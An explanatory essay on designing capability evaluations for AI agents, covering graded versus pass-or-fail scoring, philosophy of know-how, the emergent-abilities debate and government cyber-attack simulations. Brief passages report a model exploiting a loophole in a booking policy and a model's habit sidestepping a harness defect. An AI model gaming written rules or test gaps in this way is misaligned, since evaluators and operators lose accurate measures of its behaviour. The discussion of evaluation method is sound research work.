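# Capability evaluations that score degrees of practised skill in AI systems

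## What these evaluations are meant to measure

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. Developers run these tests while building a system and again before releasing it, and governments and outside institutes run them to find out whether a system could do serious harm. Many of the systems tested are agents, which are language models that can act by running commands, editing files and reading the results. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes capability evaluations from regression evaluations. A capability evaluation contains tasks that the agent still struggles with, so its scores should start low. A regression evaluation contains tasks that the agent already handles, so a falling score means that something has broken.

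Many capability evaluations report only whether the agent passed each task. Pass-or-fail scoring suits questions with one right answer better than it suits debugging or surgery, because skill that people learn through practice seems to come in degrees and skilled people often cannot fully describe what they do.

### A broken pipeline

Suppose a chain of shops runs a nightly data pipeline, a series of programs that collects the day's sales from each shop, cleans the records and loads them into a table for the finance department. One morning the table is empty because a new till in one shop has started to write the day before the month in its dates, which makes the cleaning program stop with an error. This error masks an older fault in the loading program, which loads some sales twice when it loses its connection and restarts. The company asks an agent to get the pipeline running and correct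 the totals.

The agent may fail by editing the wrong program, so that the next run stops where the last one did. It may repair the dates but miss the duplicates, so that the pipeline finishes but the totals are too high. It may get the right totals tonight with a crude fix, such as deleting one of any two identical rows, which will remove a real sale the first time two customers buy the same thing in the same minute. Or it may repair both faults well, but only on some attempts. Because a language model's output varies, an agent can start ten times from the same broken pipeline and repair it properly only four times.

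To measure how well an agent does this job, an evaluator first needs a task, consisting of the broken pipeline, the instruction and a standard of success. Anthropic advises that two experts working separately should reach the same verdict on whether an attempt passed, and that the instruction should cover everything the scoring checks. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of technical tasks for agents, found the kind of flaw this advice is meant to prevent. If the instruction asks for a script without naming a location, but the tests check only one folder, a capable agent can fail because it saved the script somewhere else.

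These evaluations always test a model together with a harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Engineers also use the term "evaluation harness" for the software that runs the whole test and collects the results. Because a score reflects both the model and its harness, faults in the surrounding software can look like differences between models. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, an interview on a software vendor's site, gives an example. A newer model seemed to do better on a test of database queries. It tended to limit the number of rows its queries returned, which happened to avoid a defect in the harness. After an engineer fixed the harness, much of the improvement disappeared.

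Each attempt at the task, which Anthropic calls a "trial", produces a transcript of everything the agent wrote and did, and an outcome, which is the state of the world at the end. The transcript and outcome may not match. For example, an agent may end by saying it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. For the pipeline, the outcome is the table, regardless of what the agent says in its last message.

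A scoring rule turns the attempt into a result. Anthropic's guide describes a similar repair job, in which the agent must fix a flaw that lets users log in with an empty password. Automatic tests check that the login page now rejects empty passwords, other programs scan the code for errors, and a second language model rates the code against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Further checks look for the right entry in the security log and confirm that the agent read the relevant files and ran the tests. The guide adds that real evaluations mostly use only tests and a rubric. The evaluator may require every check to pass, or may set a threshold for the weighted total of the scores. The rule often needs an answer key, such as the true sales totals. NVIDIA's *Agent Evaluation*, the documentation of a software kit for such tests, describes this key as reference material that the agent never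 sees.

The last step is to calculate a summary figure. Suppose that of ten attempts at the pipeline, two fail outright, three repair only the dates, one is clumsy and four are sound. Checking only the totals gives a pass rate of 50%, and also requiring decent code lowers it to 40%. Under both rules, the three partial repairs score zero, the same as the two failures. A graded score, which has more than two possible values, could distinguish the partial repairs from the failures.

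### Knowing how and knowing that

A score from ten attempts is meant to measure a lasting property of the agent, beyond how it did on those attempts. This property is usually called "capability", a word that covers two things philosophers distinguish.

Gilbert Ryle's *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1946) is the standard statement of the difference between propositional knowledge and know-how. Propositional knowledge is knowledge that something is the case, and it can be stated in a sentence, such as "the new till writes the day first". Know-how is knowledge of how to do something, such as swimming, arguing or debugging a program. Ryle imagines a good chess player who tells a bad one every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The bad player can recite them all but still plays badly, because he does not see which maxim fits a given position or how to apply it there. Another maxim about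 when to use the others would not help, since he would have to apply that one too, and so on without end. Ryle concluded that no number of propositions amounts to know-how.

Not all philosophers accept this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* describes a revival, over the past two decades or so, of "intellectualism", the opposing view that know-how is a kind of propositional knowledge. One reply to Ryle is that people use what they know without first contemplating it, as when someone leaving a room turns the doorknob and pushes. The hard case for intellectualists is a pupil whose instructor points at a swimmer and truly says, "that is a way in which you could swim too". The pupil believes her and now knows a proposition about how to swim, but may still be unable to swim. Many intellectualists answer that he knows the proposition only as an onlooker, and that know-how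 requires him to grasp it in a specifically practical way.

An evaluator doesn't need to settle that dispute, because on either account the pupil can pass a written test and still sink. A written test can also miss a skill that someone has. Ryle (1949) points out in *The Concept of Mind* that a boy can learn chess by watching games and noticing which of his own moves the others allow, and he may then play correctly without being able to state a single rule. Asking questions about pipelines therefore measures something different from assigning repairs to them. This matters in practice for language models, because they produce fluent text about almost any craft.

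A single performance is weak evidence of know-how. In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle describes a soldier who hits the bull's eye and asks whether it was luck or skill. He argues that know-how is a disposition, like the brittleness of glass, except that it shows itself in indefinitely many ways. To tell whether the soldier has skill, we look at his next shots, with a stronger wind, a different range and a moved target, as well as his past record and the advice he gives the man beside him. No single sign is decisive, but a modest collection usually is. Ten attempts by an agent to repair the same pipeline are like ten shots at the same range in the same wind. They show how reliably the agent repairs that pipeline, but rather little about how it would do with another.

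In *A Logic of Knowing How* (2015), the logician Yanjing Wang tries to define know-how precisely enough to exclude luck. Someone who buys the winning lottery ticket did not know how to win, since he could not guarantee the result, while a pianist with a broken arm still knows how to play, although she cannot play today. Under Wang's definition, an agent knows how to reach a goal, given a starting condition, if there is a sequence of actions that never gets stuck and always ends at the goal, from every situation in which the condition holds. The pianist qualifies if the condition includes a sound arm. An agent that fails because its harness gives it no access to the database could likewise qualify if the condition includes access. The lottery winner does not qualify because buying a ticket does not always lead to winning. The definition also implies that an agent that makes four sound repairs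 in ten does not know how to repair the pipeline, which is as harsh as denying that a marksman who hits nine times in ten knows how to hit the target. Wang deliberately leaves out probability as a first step. The definition also requires one sequence for all starting situations, so it does not cover an engineer who reads the log before deciding what to do, as most debugging requires.

### Knowing more than one can tell

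The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell". Tacit knowledge shows in performance, but its holder cannot fully put it into words. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) begins with a cyclist who keeps her balance without being able to say how, and who may have a mistaken theory of how she does it and still keep cycling. Polanyi argues that a skilled person attends to the whole performance and merely relies on its parts. Attending to the parts spoils the performance, as when a batsman looks at his bat and misses the ball.

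Polanyi finds the same structure in recognition. A medical student can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but the list is useless to him until he learns to apply it at the bedside. British police at the time used a file of 550 facial features, from which a witness picked the eyes, lips and chin that best matched his memory. The resulting composite picture was still only one clue among others, although the same witness might have recognised the man at a glance.

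Polanyi argues that teaching a skill works only if the pupil makes an intelligent effort of his own and discovers something the teacher was unable to tell him. People can therefore teach skills they cannot fully put into words. Tacit knowledge can be partly described, since studies of movement can uncover some of the muscular acts in a skill. Polanyi thinks these descriptions remain incomplete because the learner must still find the knack of putting the acts together.

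Know-how and tacit knowledge overlap but are not the same. Somebody could write down the way out of a maze in full, but that may not be true of how to judge a repair. A senior engineer who reads the clumsy fix to the pipeline will probably dislike it at once and, if asked, give a reason or two. A rubric made from those reasons would catch this fix but might well miss the next clumsy one. Anthropic's advice that the instruction should make clear everything the scoring checks is fair, but it is in tension with Polanyi's account of tacit knowledge. The guide reports a case in which the written standard did not match the quality of the work. Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the booking policy on a flight-booking task and so failed the evaluation as written. In Anthropic's judgement its solution served the customer better, though the airline might have disagreed.

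### What counts as practice

For a person, practice involves learning from each attempt as well as repeating it. Ryle distinguishes drill from training. A recruit drills until he can slope arms without thinking. He learns to shoot and read maps through training, which uses criticism and example and also teaches him to spot and correct his own mistakes. In a merely habitual practice each performance copies the one before, whereas in an intelligent one, Ryle writes, "one performance is modified by its predecessors". A surgeon, for example, needs to know many medical truths, but she must also learn many manual skills by practice. Saying that she acquired her skill through practice means that she operated repeatedly, found out what went wrong, changed how she operated, and applied the change to new patients.

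In a person, all of this happens to one continuous learner, but in an AI system it can happen in three separate places, which evaluators can switch on and off independently.

A language model computes its output using weights, a very large set of numbers that are adjusted during training, often by having the model predict the next word of a text. The network contains no separate list of rules. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, the philosopher Céline Budding (2025) argues that such a model can still have tacit knowledge in Martin Davies's sense: its internal structure can contain something that works as a rule and causes its behaviour, although nobody wrote the rule down. Her main example is an experiment in which other researchers altered a model's internal association between the Eiffel Tower and Paris. The model then answered as though the tower stood in Berlin, and even mentioned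 passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way there. Budding calls the evidence preliminary, and it concerns facts rather than skills. She also counts knowledge as tacit chiefly because an outside observer must work to find it, whereas Polanyi was concerned with what the knower can say. Her argument makes it reasonable to look for unstated knowledge in trained weights, but it does not establish that a model has an engineer's know-how.

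An agent can also use experience kept in its context, which is the text available to the model as it works, including its own earlier steps and their results. For example, it may try one repair, read the error message and use it to choose the next repair. This doesn't change the model's weights, so when the attempt ends and the harness clears the context, the agent loses whatever it had found out about the pipeline.

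A harness can also let the agent write notes or memory files and read them at the start of the next attempt. This preserves the lesson about the new till, but as text that another model could read just as well. A file of advice is much like the maxims that the good chess player passed to the bad one. Ryle accepted that maxims help the half-trained. How much such notes help an agent depends on how well it can already act on advice.

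If an agent's weights are fixed, its context starts empty and no notes carry over, earlier attempts at a task cannot affect later ones. Ten attempts are then ten samples of the same unchanging skill, and the agent has not practised in Ryle's sense. If notes do carry over, the agent may improve from one attempt to the next, and a learning curve, which plots performance against the number of attempts, can show whether it does.

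The 40% score for the pipeline leaves three questions open. The first is whether the evaluator should report degrees of success, and what those degrees would measure, given that philosophers still dispute whether know-how itself comes in degrees. The second is how to measure a skill when the best engineers can recognise a good repair but cannot write down everything that makes it good. The third is how far the same score means the same thing for a person and an AI system, for example when a trainee engineer and an agent each make four sound repairs in ten attempts.

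## Whether know-how comes in degrees

One engineer may know how to debug a pipeline better than another, and a trainee may know only in part. It sounds odd, though, to speak of knowing in part that the new till writes the day first. Ryle saw the same contrast in a boy who has partial knowledge of the counties of England, because he knows some and not others, but who cannot partly know that Sussex is one. Pavese (2017), in *Know-How and Gradability*, sets out the argument that Ryle and later philosophers drew from this contrast. Its steps are roughly these:

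1. Propositional knowledge is all or nothing: a person either knows a fact or does not.
2. Know-how comes in degrees.
3. If know-how were a kind of propositional knowledge, it would be all or nothing too.
4. So know-how is not a kind of propositional knowledge.

The philosopher Fred Dretske gave the best-known statement of the opening premise when he said that knowing a fact, unlike being wealthy, is not a matter of degree. If the argument works, intellectualism is false. Evaluators have a different reason to care whether know-how comes in degrees. If it does not, a graded score must measure something else, and it would help them to know what.

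People sometimes grade knowledge of facts, as in "she knows very well that he is lying". Dutant (2007), in *The Limited Gradability of "knows"*, argues that such phrases express real degrees, but of justification. He borrows a comparison from linguistics, in which a thesis can be half written or well written. Once the thesis is complete, it can be made better but not more written, so "well" introduces a separate scale. Likewise, someone who knows well that a city is unsafe knows it and has good evidence. On this reading, such phrases don't refute Dretske's claim. Piccinini and Hetherington challenge it more strongly by arguing that knowing a fact is itself a form of know-how, which includes knowing how to represent the fact and use it to guide action. If they are right and know-how has degrees, one would expect knowledge of facts to have them too.

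### Parts of an answer and better answers

Pavese accepts that propositional knowledge is absolute and denies that know-how comes in degrees. She has to explain why people talk as if it did, and she gives separate accounts of "knows in part how" and "knows better how".

Someone who knows in part who came to a party knows who some of the guests were. Pavese argues that knowing in part how to cook a dish is different, because it doesn't require knowing any complete recipe. In Pavese's example, Gianni knows one recipe for tagliatelle al ragù and tries to teach it to John, who learns to knead the pasta but not to make the sauce. John now knows in part how to make the dish. Pavese concludes that "in part" refers to part of one complete answer to the question of how to do the thing. Each part is a proposition that John either knows or doesn't know.

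The parts of a task depend on the method used to do it. Pavese's example is sorting a list of names. One method is to find the name that comes first in the alphabet, move it to the top and repeat with the remaining names. Another is to go through neighbouring pairs and put each pair in order. These methods divide the job differently, so "half the job" has no definite meaning until the method is specified. If an evaluator gives points for the steps of one repair, an agent that takes another route will lose points for skipping steps it didn't need.

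The answer must also be practical, unlike what the pupil learned from watching the swimmer. Pavese compares a practical answer to a computer program because it breaks a task into operations that the person can perform directly, just as a program breaks a calculation into operations that the machine can perform directly.

"Better" needs a different treatment. The baseball pitcher Mariano Rivera famously closed out games with one kind of pitch, the cut fastball. He arguably knew only one answer to the question of how to close, yet he knew how to close better than anybody. Pavese rules out the explanation that "better" is part of the task, so that what Rivera knew was how to close-better-than-others. Suppose Louis Armstrong has false beliefs about what counts as good trumpet playing, so he outplays everyone when asked simply to play but plays worse when asked to outplay them. He doesn't know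 how to outplay his contemporaries on purpose, but he still knows how to play better than they do.

Pavese analyses comparisons of know-how as comparisons of what people know. On this analysis, one person knows how to do something better than another if he knows a practical answer that is better than any the other knows. An answer may be better because it is more precise, describes a better method, or is simpler, more efficient or more reliable to follow. He still either knows the better answer or doesn't. Pavese concludes that ordinary language may well have misled people into thinking that know-how has degrees.

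Pavese argues that two people with the same knowledge can't differ in how well they do a task, apart from differences in things like muscle strength, because grasping an answer practically requires already being able to follow it. This protects her view but makes it hard to test. Whenever two people of equal strength perform differently, an intellectualist can say that they know different answers. The view is then compatible with any pattern of scores, which is convenient for an evaluator but is also a reason not to treat scores as evidence for it.

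### Reliability

Zhang (2022) objects in *Gradable know-how* that people could know the same answer and still differ in how reliably they would succeed. In Zhang's example, four species know the same method of hitting a baseball: watch the ball, stride, keep the front leg stable, and swing with the hips. One species has no arms and never hits the ball. The best batters of a weak-armed species hit it 12% of the time, the best humans about 40%, and the best of a strong-armed species more than 87%. Zhang thinks that the strong-armed species knows how to hit a baseball better than humans do, that humans know better than the weak-armed species, and that the armless species does not know how at all.

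The measure here is what Zhang calls default reliability, which is how reliably members of a person's natural group could do the task under the best conditions open to that group. Actual reliability would not work because someone can know how to do a thing but lack the ability. Boylan (2024) points out in *Knowing How Is Knowing How You Are (or Could Have Been) Able* that there are many well-known cases of this. The usual example is a pianist who has lost her arms.

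Zhang then rejects several ways of locating the difference in the answer. The method is the same for all four species. The success rate cannot be part of the task, with each species knowing how to hit "to the best of its ability", because the armless species would then know how to hit baseballs with a success rate of zero. Adding a description of the batter's body to the answer adds nothing about how to bat. The strong batter may find the swing easier, but a swimming instructor and her pupil also feel the same stroke differently, and she still teaches him one answer.

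Zhang admits that the argument isn't conclusive. Knowledge of facts is all or nothing, even though the evidence it rests on comes in degrees. Know-how might likewise require reliability above some threshold and gain nothing from more. The bigger weakness is that the species differ only in their bodies, and Pavese has already said that strength lies outside know-how. It is natural to say that the strong batter hits better but knows no more about hitting. The example establishes that reliability can vary while the method stays the same, but it leaves open whether the variation belongs to the know-how or to the body.

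The same question arises for language models, but it is unclear what a model's natural group would be. It might be every system with the same weights, only those that also have the same harness, or language models in general. Zhang does not settle how context determines the group, even for people.

In another of Zhang's examples, a mathematician knows the procedure for finding any digit of pi, but no human would live long enough to reach the 10^46th digit. Zhang treats finding the digit and finding it within a lifetime as separate tasks, and says the mathematician knows how to do only the first. By the same reasoning, a limit on an agent's time or computing budget is part of the task, so scores obtained under different limits are scores on different tasks.

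Young (2024), in *On the gradability of knowledge how*, proposes that degrees of know-how lie in the performer's motor representations, the internal states that plan and guide bodily movement towards a goal. In Young's example, twin guitarists who play by ear are asked how they play the opening of a song. Both answer "I play it like this" and play it, but Eric plays it well while Ernie stumbles and drops notes. Young argues that the twins give the same answer in words, so the difference in their know-how must lie in something else. On this view, practice refines motor representations, and reliable performance shows how refined they are.

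This is a weak objection to Pavese, because a practical answer in her sense is not a spoken reply. She can say that "like this" picks out a different way of playing when each twin says it. Some intellectualists have also moved towards Young's position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the more promising versions of their view may have to include motor representations that involve no concepts. Young limits the argument to bodily action and excludes activities such as telling jokes and reading Japanese, so the argument does not extend to an agent that types commands.

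### The puzzle of learning by doing

The arguments so far lean heavily on how people talk. Piñeros Glasscock, in *The Puzzle of Learning by Doing and the Gradability of Knowledge-How*, argues for degrees from the nature of practice. Aristotle had already noticed that people learn to do things by doing them, which seems to require the skill they are trying to gain. The modern version of the puzzle consists of three plausible claims that cannot all be true:

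- While someone is learning how to do a thing, she does not know how to do it.
- Learners sometimes do, intentionally, the very thing they are learning to do.
- Anyone who does a thing intentionally knows how to do it.

A novice who has made paella once under supervision now tries it alone. She often ruins it, but this time she takes the right steps and it comes out well. She surely cooked it intentionally, so she knew how to cook it. It follows that she was not learning, which is absurd.

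Each of the claims is hard to drop. The link between intention and know-how explains why nobody can intentionally roll a six with a fair die, even though people often roll sixes. One could weaken the link and require only that the learner know how to do the smaller actions by which she does the larger one, such as stirring and adding stock. Piñeros Glasscock replies with the example of an actor who is learning a historical figure's characteristic frown. The actor may frown correctly and on purpose while still learning, and there may be no smaller action by which he does it.

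His own solution adds degrees to two of the claims. A learner doesn't *fully* know how to do what she is learning to do, and intentional action requires knowing how *to some degree*. The novice knows how to cook paella, though not well, so she can cook it intentionally and still have something to learn.

This resolves the contradiction, but "fully" is hard to define. Piñeros Glasscock accepts that many activities have no upper limit, so even a master can keep learning. In those activities, a perfect score shows only that someone has reached the limit of what the test measures.

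It is also doubtful that the puzzle counts against Pavese. An intellectualist can say that the novice knows part of the answer, for example that she must add stock when the rice starts to dry, and that she later learns how much oil to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes gradual learning this way. Piñeros Glasscock considers this version himself, and he objects that neither camp explains practice properly. If know-how were only ability, repetition should be enough to produce it, but he cites research on expertise in which repetition alone made performance more fluent without producing the mental representations that experts use. If know-how were only information, the coordination that an athlete develops would be a by-product of learning, like bigger muscles. He suggests that practice develops concepts that consist of practical capacities, though he only outlines this view.

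Young's paper offers a way to account for progress without saying that know-how for any one action comes in degrees. A darts novice can reliably throw a dart, so she knows how to throw one. She can't reliably hit the bull's-eye, so she doesn't know how to do that, but she does know how to go about learning it. She either knows how to do a given action or doesn't, and she progresses by moving from general actions to more exacting ones. An evaluation can copy this by setting increasingly hard tasks and marking each one pass or fail. The frown is a difficulty here too, unless some more general kind of frowning comes before it.

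Success rate is an unreliable measure of know-how. Anyone can roll a six about 17% of the time, but Piñeros Glasscock holds that nobody has any degree of know-how in doing it. Pavese mentions that even the best baseball player hits a home run only 9% of the time, and he certainly knows how. A paella cook has control that the dice player lacks. She would lower the heat if the rice began to burn and add water if she spilled some. An AI agent that picks at random from four possible fixes, one of which works, will pass a quarter of the time. The evaluator can compare the agent's pass rate with the rate expected from guessing, and can read the transcripts to see whether the agent changes course when something goes wrong.

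### Three quantities to measure

Philosophers disagree about what counts as know-how, but they have distinguished three things that an evaluator can measure: extent (how much of the task the agent has mastered), quality (how well it does what it does), and reliability (how often it would succeed over some range of circumstances).

A single average can hide whether an agent's work is incomplete, unreliable or poorly executed. Suppose that three agents each make ten attempts to repair a data pipeline with faulty dates and duplicates, and that a sound and complete repair earns 100 points. The first agent repairs the dates every time but never the duplicates, and earns 50 points an attempt. The second makes a perfect repair five times and achieves nothing the other five. The third repairs everything every time, but its code is so clumsy that reviewers give it half marks. All three average 50.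 A company could pair the first agent with an engineer who finishes the job, and could use the second if it had a good check for failed runs. It could use the third agent's repair immediately and rewrite the code later.

Both camps can accept these measurements. Pavese suggests that someone who knows how to do a task would succeed at it in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant circumstances, and that what counts as sufficient may vary from task to task. So even a person who thinks know-how is all or nothing has to estimate a success rate before saying whether it is high enough. A follower of Ryle can take the same rate as a sign of how far the ability has developed.

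Pavese counts reliability as one of the ways in which an answer can be good, whereas Zhang treats it as separate. Reporting it separately loses nothing if Pavese is right and preserves information if Zhang is. But reliability depends on how complete and how good an answer must be to count as a success. Requiring decent code, for example, lowered the pass rate on the pipeline. A reliability figure therefore means little unless the evaluator states those requirements.

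### Whether a language model can have know-how

Most philosophers on both sides agree that being able to do something is not enough for knowing how to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of Susie, who smokes to annoy Joe. Joe doesn't mind smoke, but he hates the way she taps the cigarette packet, which she does without noticing whenever she smokes. She can annoy him, but she doesn't know how to. Similarly, the newer model in Arize's example had a habit of limiting rows, which happened to avoid a defect in the harness. An evaluator can catch such cases by changing the circumstances, as the engineer did by fixing the harness.

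Many philosophers hold that knowing how to do something means being able to do it intentionally. This view is hard to apply to language models, because we can't tell from a pass rate whether a model intends anything.

Some accounts of knowledge require less. Yildirim and Paul, in *From task structures to world models* (2024), credit language models with "instrumental knowledge", which they define by a set of abilities, and then ask separately how it relates to people's knowledge of the world. Task performance is direct evidence of this kind of knowledge. Budding instead describes tacit knowledge in terms of rule-like structure inside the model. Two agents could get the same score for repairing a pipeline, one because it has something like a general routine for tracing faults and the other because its training data contained a nearly identical repair. Only the first would have the kind of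 structure Budding describes.

For most purposes, an evaluator needs to report the agent's abilities. The internal structure behind them matters for predicting how the agent will do on the next pipeline, and a varied set of tasks gives some indirect evidence of that structure, as varied shots did for Ryle's soldier. The evaluator has to decide which routes to a repair earn credit, what makes a repair good, how much time the agent will have, and what range of faults it will face, because each choice changes the score. She need not decide whether the agent intends its repairs, whether it "knows" anything in the full human sense, or whether know-how is propositional.

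## Scoring attempts: pass or fail, partial credit and consistency

Suppose an agent works on the broken pipeline for forty minutes. It traces the fault to the new till, repairs the dates in tidy code and leaves the finance department a clear note. It never notices the duplicates, so the totals come out 2% too high. Its score depends heavily on which of four common types of scoring rule the evaluator uses.

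The attempt scores zero under a pass-or-fail rule because the totals are wrong. The rule records only whether the agent finished the job, not how close a failed attempt came or how far a successful one exceeded the requirements.

A milestone rule gives credit for each stage the agent reaches. If the stages are finding the date fault, repairing it, getting the pipeline to finish, finding the duplicates and removing them, this attempt scores 60%. Milestones show how far the agent got but show little about how well it did the work, because a crude repair to the dates gets the same credit as a tidy one.

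Weighted criteria can also cover quality. An evaluator might give 50 points for correct totals, 30 for readable code and 20 for a clear note. Our agent, whose totals were wrong, earns 50 points for its code and note. An agent with correct totals, unreadable code and no note would also earn 50. The weighted total doesn't show which criteria an agent met, and readable code and a clear note can make up for wrong totals unless the evaluator gives no points when the totals are wrong.

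A continuous measure, such as the 2% error or the forty minutes, captures one aspect of an attempt in fine detail and ignores the rest. Even that detail can mislead. If a table omits one sale and duplicates another of the same value, the two faults cancel out and the measured error is zero. Speed is worth comparing only among successful attempts, because the fastest attempt may be one in which the agent gave up after a minute.

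### Ten steps in a row

The choice between pass or fail and partial credit also changes how large an improvement looks. For example, an agent might attempt a ten-step task that ends at the first error, with the same probability *p* of getting each step right, whatever happened before. It passes only if it gets all ten steps right, so its pass rate is *p*¹⁰. It completes the third step only if it gets the first three right, which has probability *p*³. The same reasoning applies to every step, so the average number of steps it completes is *p* + *p*² + … + *p*¹⁰.

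| Success per step | Pass rate | Average share of steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 0.70 | 2.8% | 23% |
| 0.80 | 11% | 36% |
| 0.90 | 35% | 59% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 76% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 95% |

Raising the success rate per step from 0.90 to 0.95 increases the pass rate from 35% to 60%, but increases the share of steps completed only from 59% to 76%. Among weak agents, the share of steps completed shows differences more clearly than the pass rate does. An agent with a success rate of 0.70 per step gets more than twice as far on average as one at 0.50, yet an evaluator who gives each of them ten attempts will usually see no passes.

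Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the same arithmetic in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to calculate how long a chain of steps a model can complete half the time. The length is ln(0.5)/ln(*p*), where *p* is the accuracy per step, or about 7 steps at 0.90, 14 at 0.95 and 69 at 0.99. Small gains in accuracy on short tasks can therefore come with large gains in the length of task a model can finish, which is what a time horizon measures.

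Real steps are not equally hard, and errors are not independent. Sinha and colleagues tested this by giving models a list of words with a number attached to each, then naming one word per turn and asking for a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even for the best one tested, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no mistakes fell to 50% or lower by turn 15. Accuracy on each turn also fell as the conversation went on. Accuracy at the hundredth turn was lower when the researchers planted more wrong answers in earlier turns, so part of the decline came from the models' own mistakes. Planted errors did not have this effect on models that reason at length before they answer.

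The ten-step calculation also assumes that agents cannot recover from their mistakes, though they can. The table shows how the scoring rule affects the results, but it is not a sound basis for predicting any particular agent's pass rate.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

This arithmetic is central to a dispute about whether language models acquire some abilities suddenly. In 2022, researchers began to call an ability "emergent" if small models lacked it, larger models had it, and nobody could have predicted the change from the small models' results. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports that on three-digit addition, a model with 6 billion parameters was right 1% of the time, one with 13 billion 8% of the time, and one with 175 billion 80% of the time. If dangerous abilities could appear this suddenly, tests on current models would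 give little warning about future ones.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that the sudden jumps in ability came from the scoring. A model writes its answer in tokens, which are short pieces of text, and an exact-match rule gives a point only if every token is right. If the chance of getting one token right rises smoothly as models grow, the chance of getting five right in a row is roughly that chance to the fifth power, which stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply. This calculation assumes that tokens are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that they are not, but found that the approximation matched the shape of the published curves.

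They then rescored the answers of four models from the GPT-3 family on two arithmetic tasks. Exact match produced the familiar jump on longer answers. The same answers showed smooth improvement when scored by token edit distance, which counts how many tokens someone would have to change to correct the answer. They also tested the models on many more questions. On a test of 100 questions, the lowest score above zero is 1%, so a model that is right once in a thousand times will usually score zero. With enough questions, even the smallest model did better than chance.

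Their third piece of evidence came from BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. More than 92% of the BIG-Bench abilities that earlier researchers had marked as emergent appeared under one of two all-or-nothing measures, exact match and multiple-choice grade. For one model family, the jumps disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues instead measured the probability the model gave to the right choice.

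Jason Wei, a co-author of the paper that defined emergent abilities, replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that exact match is often what people care about. Somebody who asks for 15 + 23, he points out, wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but any partial credit for it would be arbitrary. Berti and colleagues make a similar complaint about edit distance. If a model answers 2724 when asked for 4237 + 5487, it has only one token wrong but is 7,000 below the correct sum of 9724.

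These replies do not refute the main point of *Mirage*, because the pass rate can jump without a jump in the probability of getting each token right. They do show that a smooth measure is useful only if it tracks something that matters, such as a later rise in the pass rate. Wei had seen no substantial evidence that anyone could use a smooth measure to predict when exact-match scores would rise sharply.

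Some jumps remain under continuous measures, which is stronger evidence against a purely metric explanation. In Wei's example, a task of writing words in the phonetic alphabet, the model's error on each token drops abruptly at a certain size, even though that error is a smooth measure. Berti and colleagues describe two other experiments. In one, other researchers scored three models of different sizes by the probability they gave to the right answer, and still found jumps on two knowledge tests. In the other, models learned facts from invented biographies mixed into ordinary web text, and a continuous measure of error again changed sharply with model size. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports jumps that occur together in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary.

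Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer an explanation that accommodates both sides. They trained many copies of the same model, changing only the random seed, the starting number that fixes the random parts of training. Around the size at which an ability seems to appear, the copies fell into two groups, one that had learned the task and one that had not, and these groups remained visible under continuous measures. The probability of landing in the successful group rose gradually with size. A researcher who trains a single copy at each size may therefore see the ability appear suddenly or gradually, depending on the seeds.

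Another study that Berti and colleagues review compared thousands of publicly available models on twelve benchmarks and found no sharp transition on any of them. This is weaker evidence against sharp transitions than it seems, because the average over thousands of models would rise gradually even if each kind of model improved sharply at a different size.

All-or-nothing scoring alone can produce a sudden jump in scores, and it probably produced many of the jumps first reported, but some jumps still appear under other measures. A pass rate that has stayed at zero doesn't rule out progress toward a dangerous ability. A graded score may show that progress earlier, but it may also miss it.

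### Systems that the pass rate did not separate

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests how far models can carry out a cyber-attack on a simulated company network. The full attack has 32 steps, and the institute estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack. It did so in three of its ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had averaged 16 steps without ever finishing. A pass rate would have scored Opus 4.6 the same as a model that could not complete the first step, while the average step count credits it with half the attack. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, a later version of Mythos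 Preview finished in six attempts out of ten.

If all 32 steps were equally hard and the first error ended the attempt, a model that averaged 16 steps would finish about 22% of the time, so averaging half the steps doesn't mean that a model is half as capable as it needs to be. Such a model would have about a 9% chance of failing all ten of its attempts, as Opus 4.6 did. That result could be bad luck, or some of the later steps may have been much harder than the earlier ones.

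Step counts also depend on the computing budget. The AI Security Institute's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and found that multiplying the budget by a given factor added a roughly constant amount of progress, with no sign of levelling off. An average of 16 steps therefore describes a model's performance with a particular budget, in this case up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

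On a second simulation, of an industrial control system, the first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the part that resembles an ordinary office network. The institute says this does not necessarily show that the model is bad at attacking industrial systems, because it did not reach the part that tests this. The later version of the model completed this simulation too. In any chain of steps, a model that stops early scores nothing for the later steps, even if it could have done them. An evaluator can test the later steps sooner by starting some attempts partway through.

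A second example, from ordinary office work, is Trainee-Bench, which Fu, Mei and colleagues (2026) introduced in *The Agent's First Day*. It simulates a workplace in which the agent is a new trainee. Each of its 50 scenarios combines two to six tasks, such as auditing transactions or leaving other work to attend a meeting on time. The instructions leave out some information the agent needs, so it has to search files or ask simulated colleagues. Programs check which milestones, called checkpoints, the agent reaches in each task, and its score is the average share reached.

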